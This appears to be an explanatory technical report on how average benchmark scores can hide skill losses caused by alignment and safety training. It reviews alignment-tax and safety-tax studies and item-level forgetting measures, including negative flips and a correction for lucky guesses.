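# Detecting capability losses from alignment training that average benchmark scores hide

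## What does it mean for a model to lose a skill that its score does not show?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Developers build it by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its output fits a very large body of examples. Alignment training is the part of this work that aims to make the model follow instructions, suit its users and refuse to help with harm. To check whether this training has weakened the model's abilities, developers can give it the same standard tests before and after and compare the average scores. A steady average does not show that every ability was kept, because the model can get worse at one kind of task and better at others by the same amount.

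### How developers train a language model

Training runs in stages, each starting from the model that the previous stage produced. A saved copy of the weights from any point in training is called a checkpoint. In the first and by far the largest stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The result is a base model, which *Controllable AI* (2026) describes as fluent and broadly knowledgeable but not yet adapted to any particular task. Many developers then continue the same text prediction on a smaller, more selective mixture with a lot of mathematics, code and text written as instructions. This stage is called mid-training, a term with no standard definition according to *Midtraining Bridges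 Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025).

Post-training is all the training that comes after the text-prediction phase. In supervised fine-tuning, such as the familiar instruction tuning, developers give the model requests with good answers and train it to imitate those answers. In preference training, they give the model pairs of answers and train it to favour the better one in each pair. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, a scoring rule assigns the answer a reward, and the weights are adjusted to make highly rewarded answers more likely. The reward may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether the solution to a mathematics problem is correct. Developers use automatic checks to train models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

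Safety tuning is the part of post-training meant to stop harmful outputs. In its simplest form, developers fine-tune a model on a mix of ordinary and harmful requests, with each harmful request paired with a refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier experiments, reports that making about 5 percent of the examples refusals is often enough to produce safe responses to about 95 percent of harmful prompts, typically without degrading general capabilities. The question is whether an average score can show that general capabilities have not degraded.

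In current practice, safety tuning is not confined to a single final step, which makes it harder to compare a model with and without it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes safety work throughout training. Reflection first filtered sexual content and personal data out of the pre-training text. From the pre-trained checkpoint, it then trained a separate model for alignment and safety. Safety examples made up 1.6 percent of that model's fine-tuning data, and safety tasks had a fixed weight of 5 percent in its reinforcement learning. Finally, Reflection combined this model with another, trained by large-scale reinforcement learning on other tasks, by having one student model learn from both.

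To find out what a training stage did, a researcher needs a matched pair, meaning the same model before and after that stage, tested on the same items. Outsiders can build such pairs when a developer publishes its intermediate checkpoints. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, released separate checkpoints after pre-training, mid-training, an extension to longer texts, supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The checkpoints from before and after preference training form a matched pair for that stage. The final checkpoint differs from the one before it by both reinforcement learning and a round of learning from several teacher models, so comparing those two checkpoints cannot separate the effects. The *K2-Horizon* (2026) release, from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence,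 includes 380 checkpoints of six models, covering every stage.

A recipe like Beam's makes it hard to compare a model before and after safety training. Each stage mixes safety examples with other material, so no two successive checkpoints isolate their effect. A clean comparison would need a second model trained the same way without them. The result also depends on which checkpoints are compared. During reinforcement learning, Beam's safety model became 8.3 percent better, in relative terms, at refusing harmful requests and 10.5 percent worse at complying with harmless ones. Merging then reduced refusal of harmful requests by 4.4 percent and raised compliance with harmless ones by 9.9 percent. Comparing the model before reinforcement learning with the model after merging would show a fall of less than 2 percent in compliance with harmless requests, hiding most of the loss from reinforcement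 learning.

### Benchmarks, items and the response matrix

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring each one. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, one of the benchmarks that Reflection ran on Beam, has 200 items. Each item has four to ten statements, and the model passes only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. The aggregate score is the average over all items in a benchmark, or over several benchmarks.

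People rarely care about the particular questions in a benchmark. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a chapter of a textbook on measuring AI systems, gives the example of a model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly. Readers treat that score as a measure of something they cannot observe, such as reasoning ability, and expect it to carry over to other questions and settings. The score alone is not enough evidence for that inference.

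The test produces a table, which Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, from the same textbook, calls the response matrix. It has one row for each model and one column for each item, and each cell records how that model did on that item. With right-or-wrong scoring, the entry Y<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if model i passes item j and 0 if it does not. The lab's matrix for MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice exam, has 48 rows and 12,257 columns. Its matrix for SWE-bench Verified, in which models repair faults in real software, has 134 rows and 500 columns. A model's aggregate score is the sum of its row divided by the number of items.

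A zero in this table means that the model did not pass the item. It does not show whether the model lacked the knowledge, declined to use it or put the right answer in the wrong form. Reflection recorded refusals separately on only one of the four biology knowledge tests in the Beam report. On the other three, it counted any response that did not match the answer key as wrong. Its staff also had to remove a stray dollar sign that some models had copied from the instructions, because the scoring software would otherwise have treated clear answers as missing.

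The average discards most of the information in the row. For a benchmark of 1,000 items, more than 10<sup>263</sup> different rows of ones and zeros give the same average of 70%. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare publishing only aggregate scores to reporting a single exam average without the evidence needed to judge whether the exam's questions work.

A model's total score holds everything its row of answers can show about an ability if all the items measure that one ability and each separates stronger from weaker models equally sharply. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu, Hardy and colleagues, 2025) shows that treating the total as sufficient in this sense implies a single underlying ability and the Rasch model, the simplest model in item response theory. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Efficiency* points out that the total is no longer sufficient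 once items differ in how sharply they separate models. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) explains that a leaderboard that reduces many answers to one number assumes that each benchmark measures roughly one thing, that the totals of different benchmarks are comparable, and that the items have nothing further in common once that one thing is accounted for. Damage to a single skill breaks the last assumption, because the items that need that skill get harder together while the rest of the benchmark does not.

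Averages also dominate for a practical reason. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many benchmarks on a common scale, uses average scores because results for individual questions are not available for many of them. This mostly affects people who rely on published results. Anyone who runs the tests on a matched pair can keep both models' results for each question.

### A loss that leaves the total unchanged

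Suppose a developer tests a model before and after safety tuning on a benchmark of 1,000 items, 100 of which belong to one skill group. A skill group is a set of items that need the same skill or share a language, a subject or a type of user.

| Items | Number | Passed before tuning | Passed after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skill group | 100 | 70 (70%) | 50 (50%) |
| All other items | 900 | 630 (70%) | 650 (72.2%) |
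| Whole benchmark | 1,000 | 700 (70%) | 700 (70%) |

The aggregate score is 70 percent both times, but within the skill group the model has gone from passing seven items in ten to passing five in ten. A gain of about two percentage points on the other 900 items is enough to cancel this loss, because there are nine times as many of them.

Even this table does not show how many items were lost or gained. A lost item is one that the model passed before tuning and failed afterwards; a gained item is the reverse. The skill group has 20 more lost items than gained ones, but that could mean 20 lost and none gained, or 50 lost and 30 gained. Across the whole benchmark, the counts in the table allow for anywhere from 20 to 300 lost items. Finding the actual number requires the two full rows of the response matrix.

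Studies have documented large differences in specific skills between models with nearly equal overall scores. *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models* (2024) sorted 46,000 items from 12 benchmarks into "skill-slices", sets of items that test a common skill. Three leading models had overall accuracies within 0.4 percent of each other, but one of them, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was on average 18 percent more accurate than the other two at computing molar mass and 19 percent less accurate at applying constitutional law. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared pairs of models with similar scores on English items. The median gap in overall accuracy was 1.24 percentage points, while the typical gap within a subject was 4.70. These models came from different training runs, so the results don't show that safety tuning shifts a single model's skills in this way.

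### Scattered items, skill groups, and languages or users

Hidden losses come in three kinds, and they call for different evidence.

Some losses are single items scattered across the benchmark. For example, the model used to correctly answer two apparently unrelated questions, one about a river and one about a court case, and now gets both wrong. Each such loss may matter to somebody, but one would also expect a handful of them if the model's answers vary a little from run to run.

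In the invented benchmark, the loss falls on a group of 100 items that need the same skill. That makes it easier to distinguish from chance, and also more serious, because it probably extends to questions outside the benchmark that need the skill. Finding the loss requires some way to group the items, because the 20 missing passes look scattered if nobody has labelled the 100 items as belonging together.

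A model can also get worse at items in one language, or at items that resemble the requests of one kind of user. The arithmetic is the same as for a skill, so the table need not change if the 100 items are the ones written in Swahili. But a person who writes only in Swahili would meet the loss in every conversation, whereas a person who needs help with molar mass once a year would meet a lost chemistry skill only that often. A loss in one language is also harder to interpret, because the items can differ in subject matter as well as language. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that a model may fail Korean items because they assume knowledge of Korean history, law or social norms, rather than because it reasons badly in Korean.

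For this last kind of loss, "subpopulation" means something different than it does in human testing. There, a subpopulation is a group of test takers, such as the native or non-native speakers who sat the same exam, and it forms a set of rows in the response matrix. In AI evaluation, the test takers are models, and groups of them are typically model families, architectures or training methods. Swahili speakers are represented only through the wording of certain items, so a subpopulation of users is usually a set of columns. Testing whether safety tuning has harmed Swahili speakers therefore involves both rows and columns, because we need to check whether the tuned model, compared with the untuned one, does worse on the Swahili items than its results on the other items would predict.

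Psychometrics, the science of measuring abilities and traits that can't be observed directly, has developed methods for closely related problems in educational and psychological testing. These methods estimate a test taker's ability from the pattern of individual answers. They can also identify items that are harder for one group than for another group of equal ability, which resembles the case of a tuned model that keeps its total score but loses a skill. However, psychometricians designed them for tests with many test takers, and a matched pair of models includes only two.

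## What do aggregate scores say about the cost of alignment training?

Researchers have usually measured capability loss from alignment training by comparing a model's average scores before and after it. Their results range from losses of almost 40 percentage points to no loss. Differences in training explain much of that range, but the result also depends on which benchmarks go into the average and how they are weighted.

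### Early measurements of the alignment tax

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, described the alignment tax as the concern that aligned models may be weaker than unaligned ones. To get a model to act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, they put fourteen sample conversations before each request, or trained the model to respond as if the conversations were there. They did not yet use reinforcement learning. On two Python coding tests, the conversations lowered the scores of small models but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, scores fell slightly for models of every size, but changing the test's format affected scores far more than the conversations did.

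*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports larger losses from turning OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by contractors and then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a kind of preference training in which a second model learns from people's rankings of answers and then assigns the rewards. The scores below are for the largest model, with worked examples in the prompt.

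| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | RLHF | RLHF mixed with text prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading) | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| RTE (does one statement follow from another?) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

RLHF lowered the reading and translation scores, while the RTE score rose. Mixing some of the original text-prediction training into RLHF recovered most of these losses, with or without worked examples in the prompt, except on DROP without worked examples. On that test, GPT-3 scored 27.53, the RLHF model 13.08 and the model trained with the mix only 15.23.

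In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tracked such losses during RLHF in OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, using tests of common sense, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. The reading and translation scores kept falling as training went on, while the common-sense score rose before it fell. A developer who tested only common sense and stopped early would have seen a benefit. The best simple remedy they found was to average the weights of the models from before and after RLHF. Both this method and a refined version that averages different layers in different proportions reduced the losses but didn't eliminate them.

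### GPT-4's exam scores before and after post-training

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the GPT-4 base model with the model after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. The average score was 73.7 percent before RLHF and 74.0 percent after, and OpenAI concluded that post-training had not substantially altered the base model's capability.

The averages are correct, but scores on individual exams changed much more than the mean did. They fell on 15 exams and rose on 13, with an average absolute change of 5.5 points.

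| Exam | Base model (%) | After RLHF (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 58.3 | 71.7 | +13.4 |
| AMC 12 (mathematics competition) | 20.0 | 32.0 | +12.0 |
| Chemistry Olympiad, local section | 51.7 | 63.3 | +11.6 |
| GRE Quantitative | 57.5 | 67.5 | +10.0 |
| SAT Math | 91.4 | 86.2 | −5.2 |
| AP Macroeconomics | 83.3 | 76.7 | −6.6 |
| AP Calculus BC | 66.7 | 57.8 | −8.9 |
| AP Microeconomics | 90.0 | 76.7 | −13.3 |
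| Average of all 28 exams | 73.7 | 74.0 | +0.3 |

Scores rose by more than 11 points on both chemistry exams and fell on both economics exams. Post-training may have helped one skill group and hurt another, but two exams per subject are too few to establish this. Mathematics scores showed no consistent pattern, with large changes in both directions.

Many of these exams are short. AP Microeconomics has 60 multiple-choice questions, so its drop amounts to eight fewer correct answers. OpenAI also sampled only one explanation per question, with some randomness, so a second run would have produced somewhat different scores. A single short exam can also shift the average, because every exam counts equally. The AMC 12 has 25 questions, and the model got three more of them right after RLHF. Without that exam, the average would have fallen from 75.7 to 75.6 percent.

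The comparison also leaves out the exams' written answers. OpenAI noted that its way of sampling those answers probably favoured the model trained to follow instructions, which made a fair comparison difficult.

### The safety tax in reasoning models

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a model already trained to reason at length before answering, on 1,000 safety examples. They tried two datasets. DirectRefusal uses a short, fixed piece of reasoning that leads straight to a refusal, while SafeChain has the model reason at length about the request before responding. They then averaged the model's accuracy on AIME24 (30 competition mathematics problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems).

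SafeChain lowered the average from 63.40 to 56.31 percent. DirectRefusal lowered it to 32.49 percent, below the 40.76 percent that the underlying model scored before any reasoning training. The share of harmful answers fell from 60.4 percent to 30.8 percent with SafeChain and to 0.8 percent with DirectRefusal. Huang and colleagues named this trade-off the safety tax and described it as seemingly unavoidable when safety tuning follows reasoning training.

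Their results for two other models are less uniform. After SafeChain training, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost only 1.01 points on GPQA, or two questions out of 198. The other model, LIMO, lost 8.08 points and became no safer, as its share of harmful answers went from 29.5 to 30.5 percent. The SafeChain paper had reported that this training could improve reasoning on some tests, a result that Huang and colleagues did not reproduce.

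Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that the wording of the safety examples caused the damage. Other models or people typically write these examples, so training on them may pull a model away from its own way of reasoning. The researchers had the model restate each example in its own words before training. They measured the safety tax as the fall in average accuracy on GPQA, MATH500, MMLU-Pro and GSM8K (school-level mathematics problems).

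Plain safety tuning of the smaller s1.1-7B lowered this average from 57.8 percent to between 18.5 and 40.7 percent, depending on the dataset. With the restated examples, the average was between 42.3 and 48.7 percent, still at least nine points below the original. But in one variant, the researchers left the original weights unchanged and trained only a small set of added ones. The average then rose to 59.2 percent, and the share of safe responses rose from 38.3 to 98.7 percent.

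Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, claim to have effectively eliminated the safety tax. Their method begins with a warm-up on 100 safety examples. Reinforcement learning follows, on a mixture of harmful requests, harmless requests and reasoning problems. At each step, the training program computes two gradients, which are directions for adjusting the weights: g<sub>s</sub> for safety and g<sub>r</sub> for reasoning. The two conflict when their inner product ⟨g<sub>s</sub>, g<sub>r</sub>⟩ is negative. In that case, the program removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

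g<sub>s</sub>′ = g<sub>s</sub> − (⟨g<sub>s</sub>, g<sub>r</sub>⟩ / ‖g<sub>r</sub>‖²) g<sub>r</sub>

A small enough step along the corrected direction does not worsen average performance on the reasoning problems in the training mixture. It can still worsen individual skills within that mixture, or skills outside it.

The averages support the claim fairly well. They cover AIME24, MATH500, MMLU and two programming tests, LiveCodeBench and HumanEval. The average fell from 65.50 to 64.82 percent for a model with 7 billion weights and rose from 73.35 to 73.84 percent for one with 14 billion. But the 7-billion model's LiveCodeBench score fell from 39.76 to 33.73 percent. Most of that drop had occurred by the end of the warm-up, when the score was 34.94 percent. The gradient correction applies only from the next stage on.

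| Study | Model | Safety training | Average before (%) | Average after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 63.40 | 32.49 |
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 63.40 | 56.31 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal | 57.8 | 18.5 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal, restated | 57.8 | 48.7 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal, restated, added weights only | 57.8 | 59.2 |
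| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SAVeR² | 65.50 | 64.82 |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | SAVeR² | 73.35 | 73.84 |

The three studies average different benchmarks, so their figures are not directly comparable. Plain training on the same safety dataset, STAR-1, lowered the average by 17.1 points in Xie and colleagues' experiment, but by only 4.0 points when Sun and colleagues used it on their 7-billion-parameter model.

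### What a finding of no loss covers

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss of general performance that safety tuning will "inevitably" cause, which rules out a tax of zero from the start. Sun and colleagues define it as

T = max(0, J<sub>before</sub> − J<sub>after</sub>)

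where J is the model's expected score on harmless reasoning problems. Since J is an average, T is zero whenever gains on some problems make up for losses on others. The model in the earlier invented example, which went from 70 to 50 percent on one skill group and kept its total, would pay no tax under this definition.

In *SAVeR²*, the 14-billion-parameter model's average score rose by half a point, but its MMLU score fell by 3.1 points. The rise depends on AIME24, a 30-problem test on which the model's score went from 66.67 to 70.00 percent, or one more correct answer. The average across the other four benchmarks fell from 75.0 to 74.8 percent.

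Whether a remedy seems to work can depend on how the benchmarks are weighted. With the STAR-1 dataset, Xie and colleagues' restated examples raised the four-benchmark average to 44.1 percent, from 40.7 percent with plain safety tuning. But the score on MMLU-Pro, which contains 12,032 of the 14,049 questions, fell from 11.0 to 7.6 percent. If every question counted equally, the average would have dropped from about 18.0 to 15.8 percent. Neither weighting is the correct one, since counting benchmarks equally gives each GPQA question about 60 times the weight of an MMLU-Pro question, and counting questions equally gives MMLU-Pro about 86 percent of the total weight.

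Those MMLU-Pro scores also make it unclear what the average measured. The exam's questions have up to ten options, so random guessing would earn roughly 10 percent. A score of 7.6 percent suggests that many responses had no answer the scorer could read, perhaps because the model hit the length limit. Failing to give a readable answer would be a serious problem for a user, but it is different from losing the knowledge.

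A model can lose a skill tested by a small group of questions without much effect on its average score. If it went from answering 100 particular MMLU-Pro questions correctly to missing all of them, its MMLU-Pro score would fall by 0.8 points, and its average across four equally weighted benchmarks would fall by 0.2. Few readers would recognize a drop that small as a lost capability.

Finally, an average reflects only the skills its benchmarks test. The three studies of reasoning models concentrate on mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. None of their averages includes translation or a dedicated reading-comprehension test, where Ouyang and colleagues and Lin and colleagues found large or steady losses. They also don't cover long conversations. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) describes a case in which preference training seems to have made a model worse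 at answering a follow-up question. One case can't show how common the problem is, but single-question benchmarks would miss it even if it were common.

### Which comparisons isolate safety tuning

Many comparisons are between a base model and its released version. These differ by all of post-training, so a gain from one stage can hide a loss from another. In Huang and colleagues' study, the model scored 40.76 percent before reasoning training, 63.40 percent after it, and 56.31 percent after safety tuning with SafeChain. Someone who saw only the first and last scores would report a gain of 15.6 points and miss the 7.1 points lost to safety tuning.

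In the GPT-4 comparison, the table labels the second model "RLHF", but the conclusion is about post-training as a whole. The two averages measure the combined effect of that training on 28 exams, so they cannot isolate the effect of any particular part or show that safety tuning caused no loss of capability.

Testing the model after each training stage helps show which stage caused a loss. Lin and colleagues compared the RLHF model with its instruction-tuned predecessor, which excludes the effects of instruction tuning. The InstructGPT table allows a rougher comparison. With worked examples in the prompt, the DROP score hardly changed after supervised fine-tuning but fell after RLHF, so the loss seems to come from RLHF. This attribution is only approximate because RLHF started from a slightly different fine-tuned model. Neither study shows that safety training caused the losses, because both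 trained models for helpfulness and harmlessness together, or for people's preferences in general.

Huang and colleagues' design comes closer, since only safety tuning separates their two models. But it measures the effect of one round of fine-tuning, and the safety content is only one feature of that round. Five passes over 1,000 examples written in an unfamiliar style might damage reasoning whatever the examples are about. Xie and colleagues' results give this explanation some support. Restating all 600 of their training examples, rather than none, raised reasoning accuracy from 29.0 to 66.4 percent. The restated examples still taught refusal, so the way the originals were written caused much of the loss.

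A researcher could separate the effect of safety content from the effect of fine-tuning itself by training two copies of the same checkpoint. One would get safety examples and the other an equal number of harmless examples, matched in length and style, with all other settings the same. Repeating both runs with different random seeds would show how much the scores vary without any change in the data. The score difference between the two copies would estimate the capability loss from the safety content, and the difference between the original checkpoint and the copy trained on harmless examples would estimate the loss from fine-tuning itself.

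Recipes like Beam's, which mix safety examples with other data, need a second run of the whole mixed stage without the safety examples. In *SAVeR²*, for example, reinforcement learning includes mathematics and programming problems, so a steady average could mean that safety training did no harm or that the extra practice made up for it. When Sun and colleagues removed the general reasoning data, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 30.13 percent on LiveCodeBench, compared with 33.73 percent for the full method and 39.76 percent for the original model. The reasoning data seems to have offset part of a loss. Measuring the full loss from the safety data would require keeping the reasoning data and removing the safety data. For a large commercial model, that means paying for a second run of every stage that contains safety examples.

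## How do existing measures count what a model forgets?

Researchers measure forgetting in a matched pair in several ways. The coarsest measure compares two average scores, and the finest checks each item for a right answer that became wrong. Most of these measures come from continual learning, the study of models that learn new tasks one after another. Researchers in that field call the loss of earlier skills catastrophic forgetting.

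### Comparing average scores

The simplest measure has the same form as Sun and colleagues' safety tax. It is the fall in average accuracy on a task, with any rise counted as zero:

Forgetting = max(a<sub>pre</sub> − a<sub>post</sub>, 0)

Here a<sub>pre</sub> and a<sub>post</sub> are the average accuracies before and after training.

David Lopez-Paz and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato extended the idea to a whole sequence of tasks in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017). Suppose a model learns T tasks in order, and let R<sub>i,j</sub> be its accuracy on task j just after it has learned task i. Their measure, backward transfer, is

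BWT = (1 / (T − 1)) Σ<sub>i=1</sub><sup>T−1</sup> (R<sub>T,i</sub> − R<sub>i,i</sub>)

For each earlier task, the formula subtracts the model's accuracy when it first learned that task from its accuracy at the end of the sequence. A positive result means that later training helped with earlier tasks on the whole, and a negative one means forgetting. The formula averages over the items in each task and then over the tasks.

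Reporting each task or category separately removes the second average. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to classify the stance a text takes, then tested it on four unrelated tasks covering science, common sense and arithmetic. They repeated the experiment at five learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights.

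| Learning rate | Mean change over four tasks (points) | Change on the worst task (points) | Initially correct answers lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | −0.10 | −0.49 | 2.98 |
| 0.0000003 | −0.73 | −2.15 | 5.35 |
| 0.000001 | −1.98 | −9.57 | 10.40 |
| 0.000003 | −3.03 | −19.63 | 17.78 |
| 0.00001 | −28.00 | −63.18 | 67.12 |

In the fourth row, a mean loss of three points hides a loss of almost twenty on one task. The last column shows that even the mildest training, which barely changed any average, turned about 3 percent of the right answers into wrong ones.

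*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) separates what a model can do from what it does by default and from how well it follows a required protocol, rather than dividing capabilities by subject. In tests on models with up to 80 billion parameters, the damage went beyond knowledge, with pronounced changes in robustness and default behaviour. Instruction tuning caused the largest relative drift. Preference training changed the models less and sometimes recovered part of what they had lost.

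A category score is still an average, so it reveals a damaged skill only if one of the categories matches that skill. If tuning damaged a skill needed for only a few items in each of twenty subjects, no subject score would fall by much.

### Counting lost and gained items

When engineers replace one version of a model with another, they use the term "negative flip" for an item that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of all items that are negative flips. The rate matters to people who relied on the old answers, since a better average does not restore the correct answers they lost.

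*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) applies this count to post-training. Each item has one of four outcomes.

| | Correct after training | Wrong after training |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct before training** | Retention | Forgetting (lost item) |
| **Wrong before training** | Backward transfer (gained item) | Non-acquisition |

With N items, their two measures are

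F = (number of lost items) / N

BT = (number of gained items) / N

F is the negative flip rate under another name. BT is not the backward transfer of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, whose measure is a net change and can be negative. Harmon and colleagues' version counts only the gains. The two shares are related to the averages by

a<sub>pre</sub> − a<sub>post</sub> = F − BT

An average therefore records only the difference between losses and gains.

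Losses and gains sometimes cancel almost exactly. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, compared 13 fine-tuned reasoning models with the models they started from. One of them, Still-1.5B, went from 48.3 to 48.4 percent on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, but had lost 8.6 percent of the problems and gained 8.7 percent. The share of items lost, which they call the Lost Score, ranged from 6.1 to 16.0 percent across the 13 models when averaged over three benchmarks. In another of Cho and colleagues' experiments, a model fine-tuned on medical questions lost 3.56 percent of the items in four other tasks and gained 3.61 percent, a net gain of 0.05 points.

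Harmon and colleagues argue for counting items because facts are not interchangeable. A model that has forgotten one American president does not make up for it by recalling another. This argument is convincing for separate facts, but counting items helps less with a damaged skill, because F is the same whether the lost items all need that skill or are scattered across the benchmark.

### The correction for lucky guesses

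Most large knowledge benchmarks are multiple-choice, which creates a problem for item counts. A model may guess right before training and wrong afterwards without having known the answer either time. Harmon and colleagues therefore assume that on each item a model either knows the answer or picks at random among the k options. Random picks are wrong (k − 1) times for every time they are right, so the share of items that are right by luck is

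x = (1 − a) / (k − 1)

At 80 percent accuracy with four options, 20 percent of the answers are wrong, which implies that another 6.7 percent are lucky and that the model knows 73.3 percent. The expected share of lost items due to chance is then

F<sub>chance</sub> = ((1 − a<sub>pre</sub>) / (k − 1)) × (1 − a<sub>post</sub>)

The first factor is the share of lucky answers before training, and the second is the error rate afterwards. The corresponding formula for gains comes to the same number. Harmon and colleagues subtract it from both counts and replace any negative result with zero:

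F<sub>true</sub> = max(F − F<sub>chance</sub>, 0)

BT<sub>true</sub> = max(BT − BT<sub>chance</sub>, 0)

They also compute ceilings, because a model cannot forget what it never knew. The most it can forget is the share it knew before training, and the ceiling for gains is the share it knows afterwards:

F<sub>max</sub> = max((k a<sub>pre</sub> − 1) / (k − 1), 0)

BT<sub>max</sub> = max((k a<sub>post</sub> − 1) / (k − 1), 0)

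Calculating the ceilings requires only average scores. *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues, 2026) used the first ceiling for a model that both interprets and generates images. The model answered about 49 percent of MMLU's four-option questions correctly, so the ceiling on its forgetting was 32.3 percent.

The correction itself is less sound. Harmon and colleagues illustrate it with a fall from 80 to 70 percent on four-option items and a raw F of 10 percent, which implies that the model gained no items. They state that about 6 percent remains after the correction, but their formula gives an F<sub>chance</sub> of (0.20 / 3) × 0.30, or 2 percent, which leaves 8 percent. The later version of the paper, by Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), repeats both the formula and the figure of about 6 percent.

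Both figures are wrong if the model is still guessing after training on the items it guessed on before. The formula multiplies the lucky answers by the error rate on the whole benchmark, which is 30 percent. But a model that is still guessing misses three quarters of these items, so the correction should be 6.7 × 0.75, or 5 points.

Harmon and colleagues explicitly assume that guesses are uniformly random and that guesses before and after training are independent. Their formula also requires that the items a model does not know after training be unrelated to the ones it did not know before. That is implausible for a matched pair, since the second model starts from the weights of the first and usually has many of the same gaps.

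| Assumption about the items unknown before training | Correction (points) | Forgetting left (points) |
|---|---|---|
| They are no likelier than other items to be unknown afterwards (the formula) | 2 | 8 |
| All of them stay unknown, and the model guesses afresh | 5 | 5 |
| All of them stay unknown, and the model repeats its earlier answers | 0 | 10 |

The remainder would be 6 if 80 percent of the unknown items stayed unknown, but neither version of the paper assumes this. The last row fits the example best because the example has no gains. If the model had made new guesses, some of its wrong answers would have become right by luck.

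The choice of assumption can affect the result more than the effect being measured. Suppose a model knows 60 percent of the four-option items, guesses the rest, and does not change between tests. It scores 70 percent both times, but guessing again on the second test turns 7.5 percent of the items from right to wrong. The formula subtracts only 3 percentage points, so the model would appear to have forgotten 4.5 percent of the items. Many of the losses that Harmon and colleagues report are not much larger.

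Real models seem to repeat their guesses more than this calculation allows. One of the post-trained models in the study, INTELLECT-2, differed little from its starting model, which could answer about 79 percent of the items without guessing. If every item had four options and every guess were independent, the correction should have left about 3 percent apparent forgetting, but Harmon and colleagues measured 1.3 percent. The formula can therefore subtract too little from one comparison and too much from another.

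Item-level data allow a better estimate. Under the same know-or-guess model, an item can be wrong both times only if the model guessed both times. With fresh guesses, there is one item lost by luck for every k − 1 items that are wrong twice:

F<sub>chance</sub> = (share of items wrong both times) / (k − 1)

For the unchanged model above, 22.5 percent of the items are wrong both times, so the correction is 7.5 points and the corrected forgetting is zero. This version makes no assumption about which items are unknown, but it still assumes that the model guesses anew each time and uniformly at random.

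### Losses by training stage and subject

Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 post-trained models with their starting checkpoints. The 2025 version used 12 public benchmarks with close to 100 subdomains, and the 2026 version added six sets of mathematics problems that require a written answer. They ran every test at least three times. They call a loss low if it is below 10 percent of all items, moderate if it is from 10 to 20 percent, and high if it is above 20 percent. The figures below are averages over the multiple-choice benchmarks, after their correction for guessing.

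| Training stage | Models | Lost items (%) | Gained items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pre-training on code | Four Qwen2.5-Coder models | 6.4–8.0 | 4.2–6.2 |
| Further pre-training on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models | 6.7–13.0 | 7.4–11.4 |
| Reasoning training of a base model | QwQ-32B and three DeepSeek-R1 distillations | 5.4–9.3 | 10.0–15.4 |
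| Reasoning training of a base model | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct 7B | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | Three s1.1 and two LIMO models | 2.6–7.7 | 5.8–9.1 |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | Seven models | 1.3–28.8 | 1.4–9.7 |

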